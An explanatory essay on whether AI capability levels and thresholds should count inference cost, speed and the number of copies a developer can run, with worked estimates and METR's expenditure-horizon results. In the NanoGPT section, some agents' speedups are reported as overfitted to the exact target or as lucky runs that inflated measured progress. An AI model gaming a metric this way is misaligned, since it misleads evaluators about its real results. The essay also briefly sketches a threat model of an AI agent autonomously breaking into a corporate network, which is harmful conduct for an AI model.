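# Should AI capability levels count inference cost, speed and the number of copies that can run?

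## What a capability level measures, and what cost, speed and copies would add

A capability level is a grade of what an AI system can do, such as "can do the work of an AI researcher". AI companies, evaluators and lawmakers use these levels to specify what a system must be able to do before a particular kind of harm becomes possible. Many levels cover how well a single running system performs a task, but not how much that costs, how long it takes or how many copies can work at the same time. People disagree about whether levels should include these factors.

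Suppose two AI systems can each complete an engineering job that would take a skilled person a week. The slow system needs three weeks and 50,000 dollars per job, and only ten copies of it can run. The fast system needs an hour and 50 dollars per job, and a million copies can run. A scale that measures only whether one copy can finish the job puts both systems at the same level. Yet in three weeks the ten slow copies would finish ten jobs, while the million fast copies could finish about 500 million if someone could pay the 50 million dollars an hour to run them.

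These numbers are invented, but a week-long job is realistic for current models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents new test results from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human expert about a working week, though they still do worse than people on work that requires judgment and has no checkable answer.

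### From threat models to thresholds

A threat model describes a path by which an AI system could contribute to serious harm. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says that building one involves identifying, analyzing and quantifying potential threats, usually with help from experts in the field concerned. In a threat model for cyberattacks, an attacker with little skill might give an AI system the name of a company, and the system might then break into the company's network, move from machine to machine, and shut down production. Each step requires some ability, so the threat model shows which abilities matter. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* considers the threat of an AI agent that attacks large corporate networks entirely by itself. An AI model that can only spear-phish (write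 deceptive messages aimed at a particular person) is irrelevant to that threat, but the risk changes dramatically if the model also has even basic knowledge of how to exploit software flaws and move through a network.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then defines each "Critical Capability Level" as "the minimal set of capabilities a model must possess" for the harm to occur. A level defined this way is a requirement on the model. An attacker also needs money, hardware, time and perhaps accomplices, and it is hard to decide whether the level should include any of these.

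A capability threshold is a capability level at which a company or a law requires extra safeguards, such as closer monitoring of the model's users or stricter protection against theft of its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). Companies set out their thresholds in published policies called safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks that existed at the time. A typical threshold, from OpenAI, applies to a model that can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats.

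The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares thresholds based on training computation, risk and capabilities. Training computation is easy to measure, but a threshold based on it can miss a small model with dangerous abilities and catch a large one whose abilities are harmless. A risk threshold, such as a maximum probability of a given number of deaths, comes closest to what people care about, but there is little historical data from which to estimate that probability for AI. Capability thresholds are a compromise, because abilities are more directly linked to harm than training computation is, and a developer can test for them. The Forum concedes that capability thresholds alone may miss facts about how people could use a system after its release. It does not mention price or the number of copies in that passage, but both are facts of that sort.

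Levels have uses beyond safeguards. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposes a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks.) Its scale compares a system's performance with that of adults who have the relevant skill. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile, "Expert" the 90th and "Exceptional" the 99th. The two engineering systems get the same level on this scale if their work is equally good.

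METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is similar. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR mostly pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, chiefly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent (a model equipped with tools, which works through a task in many steps) six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a human needs. The time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%, so an agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. METR uses human time as a measure of difficulty and does not report how long the agent takes, because that varies greatly with the company that runs the model and with the exact setup. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

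So the slow system and the fast system could have the same time horizon, but METR stops each run at a limit of tokens and time. If the time limit were two weeks, the slow system would fail the week-long job, and its measured horizon would be shorter. A scale can therefore depend on a budget even if it doesn't mention cost.

### What running a model involves

Developers train a model by adjusting its weights over a very large body of data. Inference is running the trained model. Training a large model can take tens of thousands of specialized chips working in parallel, whereas 16 such chips are enough to run DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). A developer with enough chips to train a model can therefore usually run many copies of it at once.

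A copy, or instance, is one running process of a model. Each copy works on its own task with its own context, which consists of the instructions, files and earlier steps available to it. All copies share the same weights and so have the same general abilities, but what one copy learns during a task does not reach the others unless somebody builds a way to share it.

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and companies that sell access commonly charge by the token. The price of a job depends on the tokens a copy uses, plus whatever it spends on tools and experiments. METR (2026) had agents work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and gave them continuous access to a cluster of chips for testing their ideas. Experiments made up around 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, so a price that covered only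 tokens would have missed most of the expense. METR thinks its setup was wasteful, so the share may be lower in a more efficient setup.

"Price" can also mean several things, and these differ widely in the example. In the table, three weeks means 504 hours of running time, and a human working week means 40 hours.

| | Slow system | Fast system |
|---|---|---|
| Time per job | three weeks | one hour |
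| Price per job | 50,000 dollars | 50 dollars |
| Price per hour that a copy runs | about 99 dollars | 50 dollars |
| Price per hour of human work replaced | 1,250 dollars | 1.25 dollars |
| Copies that can run at once | 10 | 1,000,000 |
| Jobs finished in three weeks | 10 | about 500 million |

The slow system costs only twice as much as the fast one per hour of running time, but a thousand times as much per job, because it takes so much longer. The price per hour of human work replaced is the useful figure for deciding whether to hire a person or run a model. METR valued skilled human labor at 150 dollars an hour in the NanoGPT study, which would put the week-long job at 6,000 dollars. At that rate, the slow system costs about eight times as much as the person whose work it does, and the fast system costs less than a hundredth as much.

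Failed attempts raise all of these prices. METR's (2026) review of ways to measure what agents can do describes cost-of-pass, which is the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success. If the slow system succeeded only half the time, a finished job would cost 100,000 dollars on average, assuming somebody can tell a good result from a bad one.

The cost of running a model also depends on who owns the hardware. *A Feasibility Condition for Confidence-Gated Tiered LLM Inference* (2026) points out that every run on rented hardware carries a charge, while on hardware the operator already owns, the cost of one more run approaches zero. (Electricity still costs something, and so does giving up other uses of the chips.) Two actors with the same model can therefore face quite different costs, which is why the paper treats this cost as a property of the deployment, not the model.

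Serial speed is how fast one copy finishes steps that must be done in order, while total output is how much work all the copies finish in a given period. More copies raise total output only if the work can be divided among them. METR gives the example of a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems, which it treats as a one-hour task done a thousand times because many people or copies could share them. Debugging a complex system is harder to divide, because each repair exposes new faults that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

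Suppose the two systems in the example are given a project of ten week-long jobs. If the jobs are independent, the ten slow copies finish in three weeks and ten of the fast copies finish in an hour. If each job starts from the result of the one before, the slow system needs thirty weeks and the fast system ten hours. Only one copy can work at a time in this case, so the other 999,999 fast copies don't help, and the fast system's whole advantage comes from its serial speed.

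Quality, speed and the number of affordable copies together make up deployable labor, the total useful work an actor can get from a model. Deployable labor depends on the actor as much as on the model. An actor with 50,000 dollars can buy one job from the slow system or a thousand from the fast one. An actor with 50 dollars can buy one job from the fast system and none from the slow one.

### A weaker and a stronger proposal

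People who want capability levels to include economics may be asking for either of two things, which are easy to confuse because both involve money.

The weaker proposal requires each level to include the budget at which it was measured, meaning the most money, tokens or time allowed for one attempt at a task. "Completes week-long engineering jobs" would become "completes week-long engineering jobs for at most 1,000 dollars an attempt", and the slow system would no longer qualify. At a budget of 50,000 dollars and three weeks, both systems would qualify. The level still describes what one copy can do, and the budget is a condition of the measurement, as air pressure is for the boiling point of water.

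The stronger proposal would make the level itself depend on how much labor an actor can deploy. A level might then be defined as "can supply as much engineering work as a thousand engineers". Money matters because it limits how many copies an actor can run.

Suppose a third system matches the fast system in price, speed and quality of work, but its developer has only enough chips to run ten copies. Under the weaker proposal, it has the same level as the fast system, since a single attempt costs and achieves the same. Under the stronger proposal, it ranks far lower. If the developer then bought a large data center, the system's level would rise only under the stronger proposal, even though the model had not changed.

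The main reason to state a budget is that results depend on spending. METR expresses an agent's score as a function of expenditure, and where the score keeps rising with expenditure, a grade without a budget is incomplete. Ord, a philosopher who has compared the price of AI work with that of human work, warns that part of the growth in the length of tasks AI can do may come from increased spending on computation. But Cunningham (2026) argues in *Expenditure on Agents* that agents have mostly either done a task more cheaply than humans or been unable to do it at all. If so, a stated budget would seldom change the grade.

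The main reason for the stronger proposal is that some threats may require more work than any single copy can do, so a level that ignores copies and speed leaves out part of what the threat requires. The main reason against it is a principle that Morris and colleagues call "Focus on Potential, not Deployment", under which a system that has shown it can do the tasks has reached the level, whether or not anyone deploys it. Prices and copy counts vary with the owner, the hardware and the date, so a level that included them would no longer describe the model alone.

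## How many copies can run, and how fast

The chips that trained a model can usually run many copies of it. A short calculation gives a rough number, based on how many tokens the model processed in training and how long that took.

### From training to copies

To generate one token, chips do one multiplication and one addition for each weight, or parameter, that the model uses. Some models use only part of themselves at a time, so the parameters in use for a given token are called active parameters. A model with N active parameters needs about 2N operations per token. Training takes about 6N operations per token. Running the model forward over the token takes 2N, and working backward through the model to find how each weight should change takes another 4N.

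If a developer trains a model on D tokens in T seconds, the chips perform 6ND/T operations per second. Dividing by the 2N operations that each generated token needs gives the rate at which the same chips can produce text:

tokens per second = (6ND / T) ÷ 2N = 3D / T

For a given amount of data and training time, a model's size doesn't affect how fast it can run on the chips used to train it. A model ten times larger needs ten times as many chips to train, but it also needs ten times as many to run at the same rate.

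Suppose a developer trains on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The formula gives 45 trillion divided by 8.64 million, or about 5.2 million tokens per second. That is enough to run 520,000 copies at 10 tokens per second each, which is a little faster than a person thinks in words. *What will GPT 2030 look like* (Steinhardt, 2023) puts human thought at 380 words per minute, which is about 500 tokens per minute, or 8 per second.

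*Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* (Finnveden, 2023) derives the same formula but adds the Chinchilla scaling law, a rule for dividing training computation between a model's size and its data. The rule calls for about 20 tokens of data per parameter. Under this rule, the chips used to train a larger model do generate more tokens per second when they run it, because larger models need more training data. Training a model with 100 trillion parameters over a year would leave its developer with enough chips to generate about 200 million tokens per second, and training a model ten times larger would leave enough for 2 billion.

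The 3 in the formula comes from training on existing text. Developers now also train models on text that models generate, which takes more compute. Steinhardt considers a method in which a model writes 32 chains of reasoning for each problem and the developer trains on about five of them. Training on one chain then takes as much compute as 8.4 forward runs through the model instead of 3. The backward step accounts for 2 of the 8.4, and generating the chains accounts for 6.4. A developer that trained this way on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days would need more chips, and those chips could later generate about 14.6 million tokens per second.

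The formula covers only the chips used in one training run. An owner may have other chips, or may want to use most of its chips for something else. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026), the best-resourced developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, so a developer with enough money could in principle rent far more computing power than it used for training.

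### What the formula leaves out

Chips usually run a model less efficiently than they train it, but the formula assumes they do both equally well. The text already exists during training, so the chips can process many tokens at once, whereas during generation each token depends on the one before, so a copy ordinarily generates one token per pass through the model. The chips must read the model's weights from memory for every pass, and much of their arithmetic capacity sits idle while they do.

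Operators reduce this waste by running copies in batches, so that one reading of the weights serves them all. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives the example of Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The weights take up 500 gigabytes and the rack can read 576 terabytes per second, so one reading takes about 0.9 milliseconds, whether it serves one copy or several hundred.

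Each copy also has its own KV cache, which stores the results of processing its context so that the chips don't have to repeat that work for every new token. With a context of 8,000 tokens, the cache takes up around 265 megabytes per copy. The chips must read the cache too for each token, and copies with different contexts can't share one. At that context length, a rack's total output rises until it is running about 870 copies. Beyond that point, arithmetic is the bottleneck, and adding copies slows each one down without raising the total. With a context of 25,000 tokens, the total stops rising at about 130 copies.

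Kimi K2.6 is also a sparse model, which means that it uses only some of its weights for each token, in this case 32 billion out of a trillion. Sparsity doesn't change the formula, because the compute needed for training and for running the model both depend on the active parameters. But a batch of several hundred copies will use nearly all the weights, so the chips still have to store the full trillion and read almost all of them. Sparsity therefore reduces arithmetic much more than memory traffic, which makes memory more likely to be the limit.

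Dividing the rack's peak speed by the operations needed per token overestimates this model's output by a factor of about 28. At 2 operations for each of 32 billion active parameters, a token needs 64 billion operations, so the rack's peak of 720 quadrillion operations per second would give about 11 million tokens per second. Epoch AI calibrated its calculation against 111 real benchmark runs and arrived at about 400,000 output tokens per second. Much of the difference comes from processing input. Epoch AI's typical request has 8,000 tokens of input for 1,000 of output, so the rack processes nine tokens for each one it writes, which alone cuts 11 million to about 1.25 million. The rest comes from relating each token to the earlier ones and from chips running below their specified speeds. In the calibration, the chips reached 65% of their peak speed in arithmetic and 30% in reading memory.

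Long contexts matter even more. Epoch AI estimated what all the world's GB200 and GB300 chips, about 40% of its AI computing power at the end of 2025, could produce if they all ran this one model:

| Input per 1,000 tokens of output | Output tokens per second | Copies at 35 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | about 570 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | about 170 million |
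| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | about 14 million |

The last column divides the output by 35 tokens per second, the slowest speed that Epoch AI thinks users would accept. The same chips can run 40 times as many copies with short contexts as with long ones. Agents tend to have long contexts because they carry files and a record of their earlier steps. But the figure of 14 million may be too low for them, because Epoch AI assumes that each request is processed from scratch, and an agent that keeps its cache between steps avoids much of that reprocessing.

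Some techniques instead raise total output. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, which multiplies output by 1.6 to 2. Finnveden adds that operators can store the weights less precisely or train a smaller model to imitate the larger one.

To roughly correct the worked example, suppose training used 40% of the chips' peak capacity. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, from October 2025, assumes inference uses 5 to 30%. The 5.2 million tokens per second would then fall to between 650,000 and 3.9 million, and the 520,000 copies to between 65,000 and 390,000.

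### Fast copies or many copies

The same chips can run many slow copies of a model or fewer fast ones. An operator that puts fewer copies in each batch, or spreads the model over more chips, makes each copy faster but gets less output in total.

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, describes a 10-trillion-parameter model running on 1,000 powerful chips of a kind that might exist in 2027. If each chip runs its own batch of 440 copies, the operator can run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second each. If the operator instead spreads the model over groups of ten chips and gives each group a batch of ten, the same chips run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second each. Each copy is then 30 times faster, but the number of copies falls by a factor of 440, and total output falls from about 20 million tokens per second to 1.35 million.

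Steinhardt is more optimistic about this trade. His rule is that an operator who accepts k times less total output can make each copy k² times faster, up to fairly large values of k. Giving up four fifths of the output, for example, would make each copy 25 times faster. In Dean's example, total output falls by a factor of about 15. By Steinhardt's rule, each copy should then run more than 200 times faster, but in the example it runs 30 times faster. Dean's figure is probably more reliable for a model of that size, because it allows for the limits of reading memory, while Steinhardt's rule is based on a theoretical scheme for dividing the arithmetic among chips. Dean also concedes that the calculation doesn't fully cover communication delays between chips, which would make the fast arrangement even worse.

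Whichever rule is right, an operator can choose many copies for work that divides easily and fast ones for work that doesn't. A statement such as "this developer can run 440,000 copies" is therefore incomplete without the speed at which they run.

### From copies to workers

People who estimate AI populations usually want to know how much human work the copies could do. To work this out, they also have to assume how many tokens a model needs to do what a person does in a day. Epoch AI tried three ways of making this conversion, using OpenAI as the example. It first estimated from OpenAI's stock of chips and reported traffic that the company's models generated about 19 trillion tokens a day.

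One way to convert OpenAI's output into a number of people is to count human thoughts as tokens. At 380 words per minute, a person thinks about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so OpenAI's output equals that of 80 million people. Another way is to look at tasks. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a METR software task that takes a person an hour. A workday is then 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI's output equals that of 2.4 million to 24 million people. A third way is to divide OpenAI's computing power by a guess at the human brain's, 10^15 operations per second, which gives only about 100,000 people.

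Epoch AI combined the first two methods and got a median estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The estimate applies only to tasks the models can already do.

The worked example is just as sensitive to the number of tokens assumed for a day's work. Its 5.2 million tokens per second come to 450 billion a day, which equals the work of 1.9 million people at 240,000 tokens per workday, or 56,000 people at 8 million. That is a 33-fold range for the same model on the same chips, much wider than the 6-fold range from chip utilization. Context length can matter about as much, but an operator can measure the context lengths it serves, whereas the number of tokens in a day's work depends on the job. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 uses far fewer tokens to translate than a person would think while doing the same job, but used several times more than a person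 would on METR's tasks.

The task-based conversion seems better for capability levels because it starts from finished work. But it also has a weakness, since it uses people new to each task as the standard of comparison and counts tokens only on a particular set of software problems.

### Published estimates

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky (2022) made one of the best-known estimates, and the largest of those compared here. He assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10^30 operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. The computation used for training would therefore be enough to run one copy for 10^16 seconds (about 300 million years), or several hundred million copies for a year each.

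Steinhardt forecast that a typical leading model of 2030 would take 10^28 operations to train, and that the same amount of computation could run the model for 1.8 million years of human-speed work, with a range from 400,000 to 10 million. If training lasts 1.2 years, the training chips could run 1.5 million copies at human speed. Steinhardt expects each copy to work about five times as fast as a person, which would reduce the number of copies to 300,000.

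Karnofsky's figure is about 170 times Steinhardt's, and the hundredfold difference in training computation explains a factor of ten. Under the Chinchilla rule, a hundred times more training computation supports only ten times more work, because the model is also ten times larger and needs more computation to run. That would raise Steinhardt's 1.8 million years to 18 million, still short of Karnofsky's 300 million. The remaining factor of about 17 comes from the estimates of how much computation it takes to run a model. Karnofsky's 10^14 operations per second comes from Ajeya Cotra's framework, which is based on biological comparisons, and is a tenth of that framework's central estimate. A Chinchilla-style model trained with 10^30 operations would have about 90 trillion parameters and would need around 1.5 × 10^15 operations per second to generate text at the speed of human thought, 15 times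 Karnofsky's figure. Steinhardt's approach looks sounder for systems that resemble today's language models.

These two estimates also measure a total amount of work, not how many copies can run at once. Steinhardt illustrates the forecast with the example of 1.8 million agents each doing a year's work in 2.4 months. The total computation is right, but if the training took 1.2 years, doing that work in 2.4 months would take six times as many chips as the training used.

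Finnveden supposes that a quarter of the computing power in the world's AI chips in 2023 is used to train one model for a year, and then to run it. Those chips would generate 23 million tokens per second, enough for about 500,000 copies at 50 tokens per second each. Finnveden doubts that people could divide most tasks well enough to use millions of slow copies, which is one reason to prefer fewer, faster ones.

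Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in a 2024 essay that the chips used for training could run "millions" of copies. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) discusses this estimate. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei repeats the figure, bases it on the clusters that companies expect to have by about 2027, and estimates that each copy would work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. At those speeds, millions of copies would do the work of at least ten million people and perhaps hundreds of millions, although Amodei adds that waiting for software or the physical world may slow the copies down.

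Dean expects a leading company in early 2027 to run about 300,000 copies for AI research at around 20 times human thinking speed, using only 6% of its computing power. For the end of 2027, Dean's detailed table gives 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second, but the summary gives about a million at 50 times human speed, which is more than twice as much work.

The table below converts each estimate into copies that work at human speed around the clock. Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million workers is based on eight-hour days, so it equals about 2.3 million such copies.

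| Estimate | Hardware | Result as published | Copies at human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky (2022) | Enough to repeat a training run of 10^30 operations in a year | Several hundred million copies for a year | About 300 million |
| Steinhardt (2023) | Chips from a 2030 training run of 10^28 operations | 1.8 million years of work | 1.5 million |
| Finnveden (2023) | A quarter of the world's AI chips in 2023 | 500,000 copies at 50 tokens per second | 2.8 million |
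| Amodei (2024 and later) | A training cluster of about 2027 | Millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed | Tens to hundreds of millions |
| Dean (2025) | 6% of a leading company's chips in early 2027 | 300,000 copies at 20 times human speed | 6 million |
| Epoch AI (2025) | The chips OpenAI used for inference in 2025 | 7 million workers | 2.3 million |

Four of the six figures fall between 1.5 million and 6 million, but this agreement is partly luck, since they are for different years and very different amounts of hardware.

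Epoch AI's estimate is the only one based on chips that a company already had, and it quickly became outdated. OpenAI's spending on computing has been growing about threefold a year and Anthropic's about fourfold, to nearly 10 billion dollars in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If OpenAI's capacity grew as fast as its spending and nothing else changed, the number of workers would have grown from 7 million in October 2025 to about 20 million a year later. Other things surely did change, since newer models differ in size and in how many tokens they use per task.

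Companies may also run far fewer agents than their chips allow. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays, each eight hours of running time, for every workday of human labor. That is 3,100 agent-workdays a day for every thousand people, far below an estimate in the millions. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. People still had to direct much of the work. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Agent-workdays measure running time, not output, so 3.1 of them could be worth more or less than 3.1 days of a person's work.

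### When each task needs more reasoning

An estimate of how many AI workers can run depends on how much reasoning they do per task. Since late 2024, developers have improved results partly by inference scaling, in which the model generates much more text before it answers. Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* in February 2025 that this shift could profoundly affect AI governance. The longer version from October works out how it would change the number of copies.

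Ord argues that if a model needs a hundred times more inference for each task, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. On the day it is ready, the model can do only 1% as many tasks as an equally capable model that doesn't need the extra inference. Ord calls the number of copies a key parameter for AI governance because it affects how large a new model's immediate impact can be.

In the worked example, suppose a task used to take 10,000 tokens and now takes a million. The chips still generate 5.2 million tokens per second, but they finish about 5 tasks per second instead of 520, so they do the work of 5,200 of the original copies.

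Ord also describes the change as a slowdown. The chips can still run 520,000 copies at 10 tokens per second, but each copy now needs 28 hours for a task that used to take 17 minutes. Which description fits better depends on whether the extra reasoning can be split among copies. If it is a hundred separate attempts, a hundred copies can share them and finish in 17 minutes. If it is one long chain of thought, the task takes 28 hours however many copies there are. Total output falls by the same factor in both cases. Amodei would expect systems with this ability to work 10 to 100 times faster than people, but on Ord's account they could be slower than people if they reach it through inference scaling.

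The hundredfold loss is probably an upper limit for a given set of chips, partly because the alternative, a larger model, would also need more computation to run. Ord cites an estimate that ten times more inference improves results as much as three to ten times more training computation. At the top of that range, a hundred times more inference matches a hundred times more training computation, which under the Chinchilla rule means a model with ten times as many parameters. Each of its tokens would take ten times as much computation, so on the same chips it could do only ten times as many tasks as the smaller model that reasons at length. Operators can also reserve the extra inference for tasks where it helps. Ord gives the example of using 1,000 times more inference on a hard mathematics problem than on a simpler, more intuitive task.

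The loss may also be brief, since the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. And Ord's argument applies only to inference that a model needs after its release. A developer can instead use the inference during training, by letting the model reason at length, keeping the good results, and training a new model to produce them directly. The new model needs less reasoning per task, so the developer can run many more copies of it on the same chips.

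## Why a capability level needs a stated budget

An AI agent usually does better on a hard task if its operator lets it spend more, because it can then try more approaches, run more experiments and check its work. A model's performance on such a task is therefore a curve that gives the expected score at each budget. A claim that a model "can do" something refers to one point on this curve, and readers can't tell which point unless the claim includes the budget.

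### Two models that change places

Suppose Model A, Model B and a group of human experts work on the same set of engineering jobs. The table gives the share of jobs each finishes within a given budget per job. The numbers are invented.

| Budget per job | Model A | Model B | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 dollars | 30% | 5% | 0% |
| 100 dollars | 45% | 30% | 5% |
| 1,000 dollars | 50% | 60% | 40% |
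| 10,000 dollars | 50% | 75% | 90% |

An evaluator who spends 100 dollars per job will correctly rank Model A first, and one who spends 1,000 dollars will correctly rank Model B first. If a capability level requires a model to finish 40% of the jobs, only Model A reaches it at 100 dollars. If the level requires 60%, Model B reaches it at 1,000 dollars and Model A never does.

A curve reaches its plateau when more spending no longer raises the score. Model A's plateau is at 50%, while Model B is still improving at 10,000 dollars, so its plateau must be above 75%. Both models' curves cross the human curve between 1,000 and 10,000 dollars. A buyer gets more from the model below the crossing point and more from people above it. The claim "matches human experts" is therefore true of both models at 1,000 dollars but not at 10,000.

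The human side of the comparison needs a budget too. At 150 dollars an hour, 100 dollars pays for 40 minutes of an expert's time and 10,000 dollars for about 67 hours. A level such as "performs as well as an expert" doesn't specify whether the model has to match 40 minutes of an expert's work or 67 hours of it.

Real curves also flatten. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) plotted benchmark scores against the number of tokens that models used. In every period, extra tokens helped less and less until they stopped helping. Most of these curves connect the best models at each budget, so they describe the field better than they describe any one model. But Ruiloba Portilla also compared two OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, at three settings of reasoning effort. The larger model scored higher throughout, but the value of extra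 tokens depended on the test, so a budget that is large enough for one test may be too small for another. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much per extra token as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, which tests customer-service agents, the smaller model gained more.

Some developers now publish performance curves. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI plots performance against reasoning effort, where it might once have given a single score.

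### Where agents fall behind people

RE-Bench (2024), a benchmark of AI research engineering tasks, compared agents with human experts at a range of budgets. According to METR's summary, the agents did better than people at small budgets and worse at large ones. PaperBench (2025) found the same pattern. RE-Bench reported results against both time and money, though its money figures left out the cost of experiments.

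In July 2026 METR turned the crossing point into a measure, which it calls the expenditure horizon. An agent's expenditure horizon on a problem is the budget at which the agent and a human would achieve the same improvement. To find it, an evaluator records the agent's progress as spending on it increases, and separately estimates how much improvement the same money would buy in human labor. The agent and the human start from the same version of the problem. METR's better-known time horizon, by contrast, doesn't fully specify how much an agent or a person may spend.

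METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model quickly. The contest fixes the hardware and the quality the model must reach, and contestants may change almost everything else. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 steps. METR (2026) had noted in an earlier piece that such contests suit this purpose because a long public record of progress gives a rough idea of how much human effort that progress took.

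The estimate of human labor cost is still very rough. Two leading contributors recalled spending 142 hours on six of their records, which together made training 9.8% faster, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had a language model use the code and discussion to estimate the effort behind every record, then raised the results to match what the contributors remembered. This gave about 16 hours for each 1%, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

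The true figure could easily be higher, because one of the two contributors also reported about 500 hours of general thinking and discussion, which METR left out. Spread over that person's 18 records, those hours would add about 28 to each, more than doubling the average of 24 hours that the two reported for the six records.

To measure the agents, METR started six models from record 78, which trains in about 86 seconds. Each agent's run could cost up to $10,000 and last up to five days. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR retested their final programs. Training times vary a little from run to run, so an agent that tries many versions and keeps the fastest will often keep one that was just lucky. These two models therefore had expenditure horizons of zero. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300.

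Opus 4.8 did best, making training about 1.5% faster, and had a horizon of $3,300. GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster and had a horizon of $2,300. People would have achieved about 4% for $10,000 at METR's estimated rate, so both agents were well behind by the end of their runs. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's, because some of the changes were too closely fitted to the exact target. The horizons count all of the speedup, so they overstate how much useful work the agents did.

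Experiments took most of the money, but METR doesn't expect a cheaper setup to greatly extend these horizons, because the agents made most of their gains early and then improved little. Lower costs would let them reach the flat part of the curve sooner, but the human line would cross it at almost the same place.

The assumed cost of human work matters much more, as METR's own check shows:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
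|---|---|---|
| 1,000 dollars | 120 dollars | 160 dollars |
| 2,500 dollars | 3,300 dollars | 2,300 dollars |
| 10,000 dollars | 14,400 dollars | 9,400 dollars |

Raising the assumed cost from 1,000 to 2,500 dollars makes Opus 4.8's horizon about 27 times longer. It also reverses the order of the two models, though a gap of 40 dollars could well be noise. The 14,400-dollar figure appears to be an extrapolation, since it is more than METR allowed for a run. METR argues that the horizon is still useful for comparing models, which seems right if they are tested on the same problem and differ by a large amount. But if a company wrote "an expenditure horizon of 3,000 dollars" into a threshold, a revised guess about human working hours could by itself move the company above or below it.

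### Why running the agent twice doesn't double the gain

If an agent beats a human with a budget of 1,000 dollars, running it ten times may not produce ten times the gain. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) explain why in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, which compares possible improvements to apples on a tree. The agent is a cheap robot that picks quickly but can reach only the lower branches, while the human is slower but can reach the whole tree. Once the low apples are gone, adding more robots with the same reach doesn't help.

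In the mathematical version, λ is the share of apples within the agent's reach. The agent finds unpicked apples at a rate r_A per dollar and the human at a rate r_H. If a company spends x_A on the agent and x_H on the human, then:

share of apples left = λe^(−r_A·x_A − r_H·x_H) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H·x_H)

The first term is for the low apples, which both can pick, and the second is for the high ones, which only the human can pick. Suppose the agent can reach 20% of the apples (λ = 0.2) and finds them 20 times as fast per dollar as the human does, with r_A at 1 and r_H at 0.05 per thousand dollars. If each works alone, they pick the following shares of the tree:

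| Spending | Agent alone | Human alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 dollars | 12.6% | 4.9% |
| 2,000 dollars | 17.3% | 9.5% |
| 5,000 dollars | 19.9% | 22.1% |
| 20,000 dollars | 20.0% | 63.2% |

The agent's first thousand dollars buys nearly 13% of the tree, and its second buys less than 5%. The curves cross at about 4,400 dollars, which is the agent's expenditure horizon in this example.

A sensible company would switch to the human long before that, when the next dollar would buy more progress from the human than from the agent. In this example, that happens after about 1,560 dollars. By then the agent has picked 15.8% of the apples, for which a human would have charged about 3,440 dollars. The agent has saved the company around 1,900 dollars, much less than its horizon of 4,400 dollars might suggest. METR proposes this saving as an alternative measure that better reflects an agent's economic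 value, but finds the horizon easier to explain and estimate.

The model also predicts that an agent will do worse on a problem that other agents have already worked on. In the model, human effort uses up easy and hard improvements at the same rate, so it doesn't change how agents compare with humans, but earlier agents take only the easy ones. Record 78 already included at least one improvement written by an AI system, which may have shortened the horizons that METR measured. On an open-ended problem, the meaning of a level therefore depends on the starting point as well as the budget.

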